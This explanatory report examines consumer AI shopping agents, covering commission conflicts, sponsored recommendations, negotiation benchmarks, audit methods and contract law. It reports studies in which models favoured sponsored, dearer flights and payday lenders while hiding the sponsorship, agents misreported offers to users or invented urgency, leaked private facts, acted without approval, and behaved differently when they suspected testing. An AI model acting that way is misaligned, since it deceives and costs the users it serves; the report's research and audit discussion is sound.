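Amazon's block on Muse is visible because users see a pop-up. If a company admits an agent but quotes it a worse price, the user sees an ordinary quote. Suppose a hotel offers an agent a room for $140. To know whether the guest would have done better alone, we would need to know what the hotel would have offered that guest for the same room at the same moment. The news reports and company announcements available in late 2026 don't contain such comparisons. Later sections cover ways to test this and the law on personalised prices.

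Refunds are even harder to judge from outside, because there is no list price to compare them with. A customer whose agent gets $40 back after a delayed flight can't see whether the airline's agent was allowed to pay $200, or whether a person who phoned would have got more. Publicity rarely mentions the customers whose agents got nothing.

The companies hold some of the missing records. Amazon told the appeals court that Comet's agent might not choose the best price. For the Comet purchases it managed to identify, Amazon could check this by comparing what shoppers paid with the other offers in its store at the time.

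## Who pays the consumer's agent, and whether it shows

A shop that allows consumer agents can also pay the companies that supply them. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones with the same delivery and guarantee, one for $100 and the other for $110, and both pay the agent's supplier a 5% commission. The supplier earns $5.00 if the agent buys from the cheaper shop and $5.50 if it buys from the more expensive one. Choosing the more expensive shop costs the buyer an extra $10 and earns the supplier an extra 50 cents. If only the more expensive shop pays commission, the supplier earns $5.50 from a sale there and nothing from a sale at the cheaper shop.

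A more capable agent doesn't remove this conflict, because it may be better at justifying the $110 offer as well as at finding the $100 one. Commission also weakens the incentive to haggle. On the used car, a 5% commission is $1,100 at a price of $22,000 and $1,150 at $23,000, so the supplier loses $50 by saving the buyer $1,000.

Other payments can have similar effects. Advertisers pay for prominence, and an agent's supplier may prefer merchants that use its payment system. A retailer that owns the agent earns its full profit margin when the agent picks one of the retailer's own products. A company that supplies agents to both shoppers and shops has some customers who want lower prices and others who want higher ones, and the shops may well pay it more.

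These payments matter only if they affect what the agent does. A supplier could write its preference into the prompt or the ranking software. It could also create a bias without meaning to, by testing several versions of an agent and keeping the one that brings in the most revenue.

### What suppliers earn and what they promise

OpenAI has already changed how it makes money from shopping. Early in 2026 it charged merchants 4% on sales that shoppers completed inside ChatGPT using its Instant Checkout feature. When several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, according to an OpenAI list quoted by Mass Market Retailers. OpenAI said this improved the user's experience, and buying without leaving the chat is convenient, but the ranking also favored merchants that paid OpenAI a fee. Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot charged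 merchants no extra fee at the time, according to The Keyword.

OpenAI has since ended the checkout scheme, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that product results are not ads. The company now ranks merchants on factors "like" availability, price, quality and whether they make the product or are its main seller, so it may consider other factors too. The page also warns that the first price a shopper sees may not be the lowest. Shoppers can select the product to see other merchants' prices, but someone in a hurry could overpay even if no merchant has paid for its position.

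On 13 November OpenAI announced a way for its personal agents, called dots, to pay for purchases. At first, OpenAI is offering the service only to American subscribers on the Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI is initially taking no cut of these purchases. Pro subscribers also see no ads, so for now the users whose agents can pay are those whose purchases give OpenAI the least reason to favour a seller.

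ChatGPT's Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go, have carried ads since February 2026, starting in the United States. OpenAI says in *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads run on a separate system and do not influence answers. They appear below the answer with a label, and by default the model has no access to them. OpenAI chooses among eligible ads by relevance and advertisers' bids. In March it reported in *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. That is mildly reassuring, but people can still trust a service if they don't notice that it is costing them money.

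OpenAI is also starting to supply agents to businesses. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad in ChatGPT opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. A separate product, Business Agents, answers shoppers' questions for eligible American companies. Shopify's merchants can now advertise in ChatGPT, according to *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Nichols, 2026). Amazon blocks rivals' agents from its own shop, but MediaPost's *Amazon Lets Advertisers Into ChatGPT Through OpenAI Partnership* (2026) reports that businesses that advertise through Amazon can also advertise in ChatGPT.

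A company that ran both agents could, in principle, pass the shopper's limit to the seller. OpenAI says that an advertiser sees only the messages a person sends to it directly. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the broker could take the whole surplus because it controlled the only channel between buyer and seller. OpenAI doesn't have that control, since shoppers can leave ChatGPT and visit the shop's website.

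Amazon has a conflict of interest because it owns both the shopping agent and the shop. In May 2026 it combined its shopping features into Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a user's purchase history, preferences and audio data. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising affect its recommendations.

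Specialised services are paid in very different ways. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a 20% commission at Daydream, an AI shopping service. At that rate, the more expensive headphones would earn the supplier $2 more than the cheaper ones. CarEdge charges the buyer $40 a month whatever the car costs, so the fee itself gives CarEdge no reason to prefer a high price.

### Models told about a sponsor

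For *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave 23 models the job of selling flights for a booking company. The company's prompt encouraged, but did not require, the model to favour certain airlines that paid it commission. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the other. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

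Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. The last column shows how often they then failed to disclose the sponsorship, averaged across the published conditions.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
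|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the sponsor least often, but when it mentioned the sponsor, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in this second test. A customer could therefore check every fact, find nothing wrong, and still not know why the model had mentioned the other airline.

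In a further test, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. Most models responded more to the customer's wealth than to the commission. This suggests that the models were mostly following the company's stated wishes rather than calculating its income, although some already recommended the sponsor so often that a larger commission could hardly raise the rate.

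Telling a model to serve only the customer often helped, but not reliably. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time in many cases.

These tests apply better to a retailer's own agent than to one a shopper chooses independently, because the model worked for the booking company. They show how much a supplier could achieve with a few lines in a prompt, but not whether OpenAI or any other supplier has written such lines.

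*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. The general finding held up, but GPT-4o's rate was 45%, well below the roughly 71% implied by the original study. Maier and colleagues think OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies. They also found that small choices in how the test was run could shift the results by tens of percentage points. In one early version, the model judging the answers ran out of room to reply, and the measured rate fell to 4.7%.

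They then tried a remedy any shopper could use. When the customer first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, the sponsored rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and zero for the two OpenAI models. A flight at twice the price is hard to justify when the prices are side by side. The table might work less well when the offers differ in many ways, and it can't help if the agent leaves out the best offer. Someone who lets an agent buy unsupervised could ask it to make the comparison before it pays, though Maier and colleagues didn't test that.

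The worst results came when customers were in financial distress. With payday lenders as sponsors, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 95.8%. Maier and colleagues counted any answer that named a lender or this type of loan as promotion, even if it was a warning, but a check of 30 answers suggested that warnings were rare. In the original study, the newer GPT-5.1 recommended such loans 71% of the time. Someone who takes an expensive loan on an agent's advice could lose far more than the $10 a shopper loses by overpaying for headphones.

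### Whether shoppers notice

On an ordinary results page, a shopper can scroll past the sponsored products. An agent returns a short list, and Manchon (2026) points out in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that the shopper can't see which products the agent dropped or whether a seller paid to be included.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how this affects people. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

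The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that really were. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the service promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
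| Same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot sold far more sponsored books when it argued for them than when it only put them first. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of answers, as long as they stay out. Sponsored Agents are closer to the fourth row of the table, because a shopper talks to an agent that openly represents a business. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

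The experiment is better evidence that the chatbot influenced people than that it harmed them. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. About 5% of people in the persuasion groups switched from keeping the book to taking the dollar after learning which books were sponsored. A firm would presumably promote its most profitable products instead of random ones, and buyers could then lose more.

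An agent can also steer a shopper by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility with simulated shoppers. If the sponsored headphones are excellent at blocking noise but have a poor battery, an agent that asks only about noise could recommend them as the best match for the shopper's answers. The recommendation would look personal and honest, and even a careful shopper might not think to ask about the battery.

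### What the agent reveals about its user

A good consumer agent has a lot of information about its user, which sellers could use to set prices. In the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, Ben Winters calls agents a "dream scenario for surveillance pricing", which means using personal data to decide what each customer pays. He argues that agents get more data, trust and access than earlier services and bear less responsibility.

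An agent may reveal its user's spending limit even if it never states a number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent shop for headphones from a seller's agent. They gave some buyers' agents a description of the user, such as a graduate student short of money or an audiophile with an expensive stereo, and gave others a budget with strict orders to keep it secret. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

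The researchers had assigned each description a limit between $50 and $500. For each $100 increase in that limit, the estimate rose by about $100 when the agent had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. The estimates were off by an average of $48 with a description and $92 with a secret budget. Removing all personal details from the conversations made little difference, because the agents' questions and hesitations still reflected the kind of user they had. For example, an agent that asks whether better headphones are worth another $40 suggests a user with little money.

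This suggests giving an agent a private budget instead of the user's personal background, though the agent would then know less about what the user would like. However, the seller's agent in this experiment had instructions not to bring up money. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, many buyer agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, so a budget could be the riskier choice with a weak agent and a pushy seller.

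The test has other limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, so the agent making the estimates may have been unusually good at reading a buyer that ran on the same model. The shoppers were invented, and real ones may be harder to judge, since a graduate student, for example, may have rich parents. The seller did not use the estimates to raise its prices. Alavi and Nozari still established that the conversation can reveal this information, and a seller's software could easily collect it.

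A seller may also learn about a consumer through the company that supplies the agent. OpenAI says it never gives advertisers a user's chats or memories, but it may use both to choose ads if the user leaves personalisation on. A shop that aims an ad at people looking for luxury headphones can still infer that someone who clicks on it is probably looking for them.

Evidence that businesses already use agents' data to raise prices is much weaker. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor, but the price of each flight stayed the same. Manchon describes a test in which volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. A dozen eggs from one Safeway cost between $3.99 and $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said that it had varied the prices at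 random without using personal data, and it later ended its price tests. The volunteers' results show that online customers can pay different prices at the same shop, but not that those prices were based on their personal data.

In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on a draft policy about personalised prices. *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'* (Novak, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman said businesses may break existing law if they don't tell consumers how personal data affects a price. Winters's warning is therefore plausible, and regulators take the practice seriously, but the evidence so far concerns only what agents make possible.

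### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers also know more than the people they advise and could profit from it. The law makes them fiduciaries, who must put the patient's or client's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational agents on this model. Loyal Agents, a joint project of Stanford researchers and Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, has a similar aim. The idea is older than today's shopping agents. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites work on "AI loyalty" from 2020.

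An agent can be helpful without being loyal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a loyal agent as one whose actions benefit only its principal. An agent that quickly finds good headphones for $110 has helped the user, but it has not been loyal if it passed over a $100 offer to earn a commission for the company that supplies it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the duty of loyalty covers everything connected with the relationship, which would include what the agent does with the user's data.

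In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, Genasci Smith and colleagues turn this into four obligations for the companies that develop and operate agents.

- They should disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- They must not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
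- They should get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

The duty would fall on companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, since users rarely see the options an agent rejected and may have no better alternative. Salvi and colleagues' results support this view, because over half of the people who got a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

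The proposal would not protect most shoppers right away, because Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to start with fields such as health care and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist. They also expect private lawsuits to achieve little by themselves, because users can't see a breach and usually lose too little to sue over. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would forbid agents from benefiting their suppliers in ways that harm the user, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

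### Free services and unclear wishes

One objection is that somebody has to pay for the agent. OpenAI says ads help keep ChatGPT available on its free and cheap plans. If a person spends $3,000 a year through an agent, a 4% commission brings in $120, so a supplier that takes no commission would need to charge about $10 a month instead. The people least able to pay could end up with a worse agent or none, which is the inequality Sharp and colleagues worry about.

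The duty in Genasci Smith and colleagues' brief would still allow ads and commissions, as long as they were disclosed and didn't lead the agent to act against the user. A supplier could also charge every merchant the same flat fee per sale. It would earn as much from the $100 headphones as from the $110 pair, though it would still have a reason to encourage people to buy something. With percentage commissions, steering buyers toward higher prices is an expensive way to fund an agent. When both shops pay 5%, the buyer loses $10 to bring the supplier 50 cents, and most of the rest goes to the more expensive shop. The buyer would be better off paying the supplier an extra dollar to get the cheaper offer, but can't make that deal without knowing about the conflict.

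OpenAI already offers a free version without ads, which allows fewer messages and leaves out some tools, such as image generation. A free service therefore doesn't have to carry ads, although paying users and those who see ads presumably help to fund this one.

Merchants may object that an agent loyal to shoppers will not sell for them. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) responds that merchants should have their own selling agents, whose commercial role is disclosed and which have access to accurate product facts. The general assistant could then compare brands without favouring any. Sally Hubbard similarly argues in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent works for a company. The second option relies on disclosure, so it has the weakness already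 described.

The hardest objection is that a person's interest is often unclear. The more expensive headphones might arrive two days sooner, and the buyer may not have said whether that matters. After a five-minute chat, agents in *Project Swap* agreed with their users on only 61% of pairs of books, even though those agents had no sponsors. A court could hardly treat every poor choice as disloyal, and a supplier could defend almost any choice by naming some advantage of the product.

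A narrower rule would avoid part of this problem by forbidding the agent to let sellers' payments affect its choice. Nobody would have to decide whether the buyer should value speed over $10. If the agent picks the $110 headphones when their seller pays commission and the $100 pair when it doesn't, the payment has changed the choice, whichever pair the buyer would have preferred. OpenAI already promises something close to this for its ads. The rule would not catch an agent that is bad at shopping, but a duty of loyalty can't fix that.

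## How to check whose interests prevailed

Suppose a consumer agent buys the used car for $22,500. The buyer would have paid up to $24,000, so the deal leaves them $1,500 better off. But unless they know the lowest price the dealer would have accepted, they can't tell what share of the surplus that is. They also can't tell how a different agent would have done. It might have bought the car for $21,500 or failed to reach a deal.

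Chance makes a single price even less informative, since the same agent might have paid $22,000 for the same car on another day. Most ways to fill in the missing figures require something an ordinary shopper doesn't have.

### Known limits and a scripted opponent

Anyone who knows both reservation prices can calculate each side's share of the surplus. A human salesperson may have no exact minimum in mind, but a company may well write one into its agent's instructions. Automated sales could therefore be easier to audit than human ones if the company disclosed that minimum. The buyer's limit can be harder to establish, because people often don't know the most they would pay.

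Even when both limits are known, an agent's share of the surplus depends on its opponent. An agent that takes 70% of the surplus from another model may be a strong buyer, or it may have met a weak seller. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the opponent with a script in a test called TERMS-Bench. The software gives the scripted side a limit, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Formulas then choose its moves. It never accepts an offer worse than its limit. Within that limit, it is more likely to accept if the offer is good, its need is urgent or the deadline is close. If it doesn't accept, it usually moves its own price part of the way towards its limit. GPT-5.2 writes the messages after the formulas have set the price.

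Thirteen models each went through the same 1,800 negotiations against a scripted opponent, half as buyer and half as seller. The script had six versions. In some, the opponent's messages reflected its real stance, while in others they revealed nothing. One version made erratic offers, and another was hostile throughout. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides.

Zhang and colleagues report six main measures:

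- the share of possible deals that the agent closed
- its average share of the surplus in those deals
- its share of the surplus overall, counting failed negotiations as zero
- how often it agreed to a deal when no price suited both sides
- how accurately it guessed the other side's limit, urgency and stance
- how often it broke a serious rule, for example by offering a price worse than its own limit.

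The table shows the first three for some of the models. The last row is for a simple program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

| Agent | Deals closed | Share in closed deals | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
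| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Doubao closed more deals than any other model but got 17 percentage points less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6. That difference would be worth about $690 on the used car. GPT-4o-mini did worse than the simple program.

Because the script is known, Zhang and colleagues could also calculate the best strategy against it and investigate why a model fell short. They reran negotiations after telling the model the other side's limit, urgency and stance. This closed only 2% of GPT-4o-mini's gap to the best strategy, so its problem was mainly how it bargained rather than what it knew. All 13 models also got a smaller share when the other side's messages reflected its real stance than when they revealed nothing. Warm messages led agents to concede too much.

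Twelve of the 13 models, all but GPT-4o-mini, took a larger share in closed deals as sellers than as buyers. The median difference was 3.7 percentage points, or about $150 on the used car, and the largest was 13.6 points, for Claude Opus 4.7. Sellers closed slightly fewer deals, but the same 12 models still did better overall as sellers. Naming the first price can't explain this advantage, because each model opened half of its negotiations in each role. It may explain why sellers did better in the simulations by Bergemann and colleagues, where they always named the first price. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models have learned to ask high as sellers or whether the permitted range of prices gave sellers more room.

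This result means that a score averaged over both roles will usually overstate how well an agent buys. It doesn't prove that a dealer would beat a customer who uses the same model, because the models faced a script rather than each other. The ranking of models was similar when Zhang and colleagues based the prices on the Amazon price histories of 831 products, but the script stayed the same, and a real company's agent could behave quite differently.

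### Running the negotiation again

Researchers can replay a simulated negotiation with a different model for the buyer, but replaying a real one this way requires the dealer's help, because only the dealer can rerun its agent with the same private instructions. A recording of the conversation isn't enough, since the dealer's recorded reply no longer fits once the new model sends a different message. The supplier of a consumer agent could build an imitation of the dealer's agent, but the result would depend on how good the imitation was.

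A replay can also measure how much a single sentence changes the outcome. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested consumer agents that negotiated refunds, medical bills, deposits and similar matters with a scripted opponent. A careful rule-based agent obtained on average 70% of the most that an agent could gain without breaking its duties to the user. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit, the figure fell to zero, because the script makes the opponent offer exactly that limit and hold to it. Liu acknowledges that today's models often fail to exploit such information, so the zero is a worst case. Repeating the test with a company's own agent in place of the script would show how much the user actually loses when the limit is revealed.

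Replays can also measure a shop's influence over an agent, but only if the auditor varies the price. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), GPT-4o chose between products with different sales messages. When prices were equal, it chose the product with a scarcity message 95% of the time and the one with a message about gains or losses 72% of the time. But the scarcity message could make up for a smaller price difference than the message about gains or losses could. Counting choices at equal prices therefore ranks the two messages in the wrong order, because the shopper's loss depends on how much extra the agent will pay.

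### Test purchases and market prices

Outsiders can make test purchases without the company's help. Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union did this with the grocery delivery company Instacart, as Groundwork's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes. They had 437 volunteers in four cities add the same items from the same shop to their baskets at the same time, and stop before paying. The groups then compared screenshots of the prices (Gardner and Gedye, *Same Cart, Different Price*, 2026). Almost three quarters of the items had more than one price. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* reports that the same basket from a Seattle-area Safeway cost between $114.34 and $123.93, and that only 8% of shoppers got the lowest total.

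The same design would work for agents. Volunteers could request the same hotel room and dates at the same moment, with some randomly assigned to use an agent. Comparing the quotes would show whether the hotel offers agents worse prices, and adding a second agent with a different model would show whether the model matters. The testers would need many such pairs because a single price gap could be due to chance. Instacart's random price tests, for example, could give an agent the $123.93 basket and a person the $114.34 one without any discrimination against agents.

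Haggling is harder to test this way, because testers have to negotiate until the dealer makes a final offer, and two buyers who want the same car may affect each other's price. Price comparisons also don't reveal a company's reasons. To check Instacart's denial that it uses personal data, testers would have to vary one characteristic at a time, such as an account's shopping history, and see whether the price changed.

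Comparing the price with the market is much easier. If similar cars sold for an average of $23,000 last month, $22,500 looks like a good price, though the dealer might have accepted far less and the other cars may have had better gearboxes. If sellers' agents have stopped undercutting each other, the average will be too high, and any buyer's agent that matches it will appear to have done well.

### Whether it bought the right thing

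None of these price comparisons would catch an agent that gets an excellent price on the wrong product. One check is to have users rank the options before they see the agent's choice, because afterward they may talk themselves into liking what they got. Anthropic did this with books in *Project Swap*. This avoids relying on satisfaction ratings, which in *Project Deal* couldn't establish whether people noticed a weaker agent. But the ranking covers only the listed options, so it won't reveal a better product that the agent never found.

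Counting rejected suggestions is easier, but the count is harder to interpret. Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggested. People also reject most of what they see on an ordinary results page, so the figure needs to be compared with the rejection rate there. The measure doesn't work for agents that buy without asking, because their users have no chance to reject a suggestion.

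A ranking also leaves out the price. Suppose a user would pay up to $130 for one pair of headphones and $125 for another. If the first costs $110 and the second $100, the user gains $20 from their favourite and $25 from the other pair, so an agent that picks the favourite leaves them $5 worse off. Asking people how much they would pay for each option would capture this, though the answers will be rough. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) uses this kind of accounting in an artificial market to measure both consumers' surplus and sellers' payoffs. It also presents the same fees in economically equivalent ways, so if an agent's choice changes with the presentation, the change can't be due to a difference in cost.

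### How many purchases it takes

Suppose an auditor suspects that one agent pays 2% more than another. Prices for comparable purchases vary by 10% (one standard deviation) for other reasons, such as the condition of the goods or the time of day. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and accepts a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. If each agent makes its own set of purchases, the number needed per agent is about

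2 × (2.8 × 10 / 2)² = 392

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance. The audit therefore needs about 390 purchases per agent, or 780 in total.

Now suppose that the auditor can replay each negotiation with both agents. The car and the dealer are the same within each pair, so most of the other variation cancels out. If the price differences between the two agents have a standard deviation of 4%, the number of pairs needed is about

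(2.8 × 4 / 2)² = 31.4

About 32 pairs are enough. With either method, detecting a 1% difference would take four times as many.

A single shopper can't do this, because someone who makes ten negotiated purchases a year would need 78 years to make 780. With ten purchases per agent, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 13% or more. They can still ask two agents for a quote on the same product and take the lower one, which saves money but proves nothing about either agent.

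A consumer group can detect much smaller differences. If it split 437 volunteers into two equal groups, it could detect a difference of about 2.7%. If every volunteer collected both an agent's quote and their own, and the differences between the two had the 4% spread in the example, it could detect about half a percent. These calculations assume that the quotes are independent. Hundreds of quotes from one shop on one morning may all reflect the same temporary promotion, so the group should test different shops on different days.

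A regulator that could demand a company's sales records might compare 10,000 sales to agents with 10,000 to people and detect a difference of 0.4%. But people who use agents may buy different things or shop at different times, and more records won't remove that bias. The regulator would learn more by having the company replay a random sample of negotiations under supervision, and by obtaining the minimum prices the company gave its agent.

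### What messages and signatures prove

A good price doesn't show that the agent was honest with its user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that told its user the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, and some of the negotiations included a simulated user who answered questions and had to approve the deal. In 14.3% of the games with a user, an agent misreported something to its user, falsely claimed to have done something, or invented a reason to hurry. This behaviour was unrelated to how much the user gained, so an auditor would need a log of the messages, not just the prices, to detect it.

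Agents obtained 13.7% more on average when a user was involved, but the gain disappeared if the user only sent stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". An audit that gives an agent fixed instructions and no further input may therefore misjudge a service whose customers answer the agent's questions.

Software can check for some kinds of misconduct. Liu put distinctive private facts, such as a diagnosis or an account balance, into the agents' instructions and searched their messages for them. The software also checked whether agents revealed the user's limit, accepted terms worse than that limit, or acted without required approval. Across 17 open models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one of these breaches. The rate may be lower for the best commercial agents, because most of these models ran without extended reasoning. The same search would work on commercial agents' logs.

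Signatures help reveal whether a company edited a log before handing it over. Under AP2, Google's payment specification, the merchant signs the final checkout, including the items and the price. The buyer's authorisation includes a hash of that checkout, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text. If the user has only signed limits in advance, the agent signs for the specific purchase with its own key. A second authorisation covers the payment. UCP, a related shopping standard, requires the authorisation to contain the merchant's signature, which binds both sides to the same terms.

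If the dealer signed a checkout for $22,500, it can't credibly claim later that the price was $23,500. The buyer can't easily deny having signed a limit of $24,000 either. But the signatures don't prove that the agent compared other sellers, reported their offers honestly or got a good price, or that the user understood the limits. AP2 starts with the checkout and doesn't record the bargaining that led to it. It also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents or how a consumer could get them. To cover the bargaining too, both agents could sign each message as they send it.

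An auditor would also need to know which model and version each side used, since rerunning the negotiation with a later version might produce a different price. If the supplier of the consumer's agent disclosed its commission on each sale, the auditor could check whether the agent passed over better offers from sellers that paid lower commissions.

### Who could run the checks

Suppliers have the most data about their own agents, but they also benefit from good results. Outsiders can do much of the testing themselves. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that of nine models sent on 6,156 shopping trips, only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. Such tests can compare models in an invented shop, but they can't show how a particular retailer treats them. Consumer groups can test real companies, and Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests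 on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits an investigation by such groups with ending Instacart's price experiments. Testing agents this way would be difficult on sites that block them, such as Amazon.

Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that a model's ability to recognise a test can differ substantially from its tendency to act differently because of it. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also cites an outside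 evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Test purchases on live sites should be less affected, because they look like ordinary shopping to the agent. But the company could easily spot testers who, for example, request the same hotel room several hundred times without booking it, and could then quote them better prices. Auditors can reduce this risk by using volunteers' existing accounts and completing some of the purchases.

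Companies and consumers have the most reason to keep the most useful records private. A dealer that published its minimum prices would reveal to every buyer's agent the lowest price it would accept. An auditor could instead examine the minimums in confidence and publish only the average surplus share. For replays, the auditor could choose the cases and watch while the company ran its agent on its own computers, so the company wouldn't have to hand over the agent's instructions. The company might still prepare a more generous agent for the replays, so the auditor would need to compare the replayed prices with those in signed checkouts from ordinary sales.

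Consumers' logs may contain details of their health, debts and spending limits. Tests with invented customers, such as Liu's, avoid this problem but can't show what happened to a particular person. To check that, the person has to agree to share their own log. AP2 limits what each party sees by having the agent show only the conditions needed to check a purchase. If those include a maximum price, the merchant learns it too late to affect the current sale, but could use it the next time the customer's agent comes to buy.

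## What contract and consumer law say when agents make the deal

An audit can show that a consumer agent overpaid, or that a shop misled it. Contract law determines whether the consumer still has to pay, and consumer law determines whether the shop did anything wrong. Legislators wrote most of these rules for people who read web pages and click buttons, so lawyers often have to argue by analogy. Some of the relevant texts are binding law, while others are models that a legislature may copy, proposals for new law, or guidance on how a regulator reads existing law.

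### Whether the buyer has to pay

In the United States, the main law on contracts between machines is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. Massachusetts's version of this rule is in the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect if the law attributes the agent's action to the person who would be bound.

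UETA treats an electronic agent as its user's tool. According to the Act's official comments, the intention that a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. A human agent who ignores instructions may fail to bind the client if the other side had no reason to think the agent had authority to make the deal. It is harder for a user to escape a deal on that ground when the agent is a tool. The drafters assumed that electronic agents would stay within their preset programming, but they expected courts to adapt if software learned to act autonomously. A language model that haggles in its own words comes close to such software, but section 14 has no exception for it.

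Suppose the buyer of the used car sets a limit of $24,000 and their agent agrees to pay $25,000. The contract binds the buyer unless a rule on mistakes releases them. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* contains one for individuals, from Section 10 of UETA. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent can undo it if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They have to report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The company's terms can't remove this right, so the company has a good reason to add a confirmation page.

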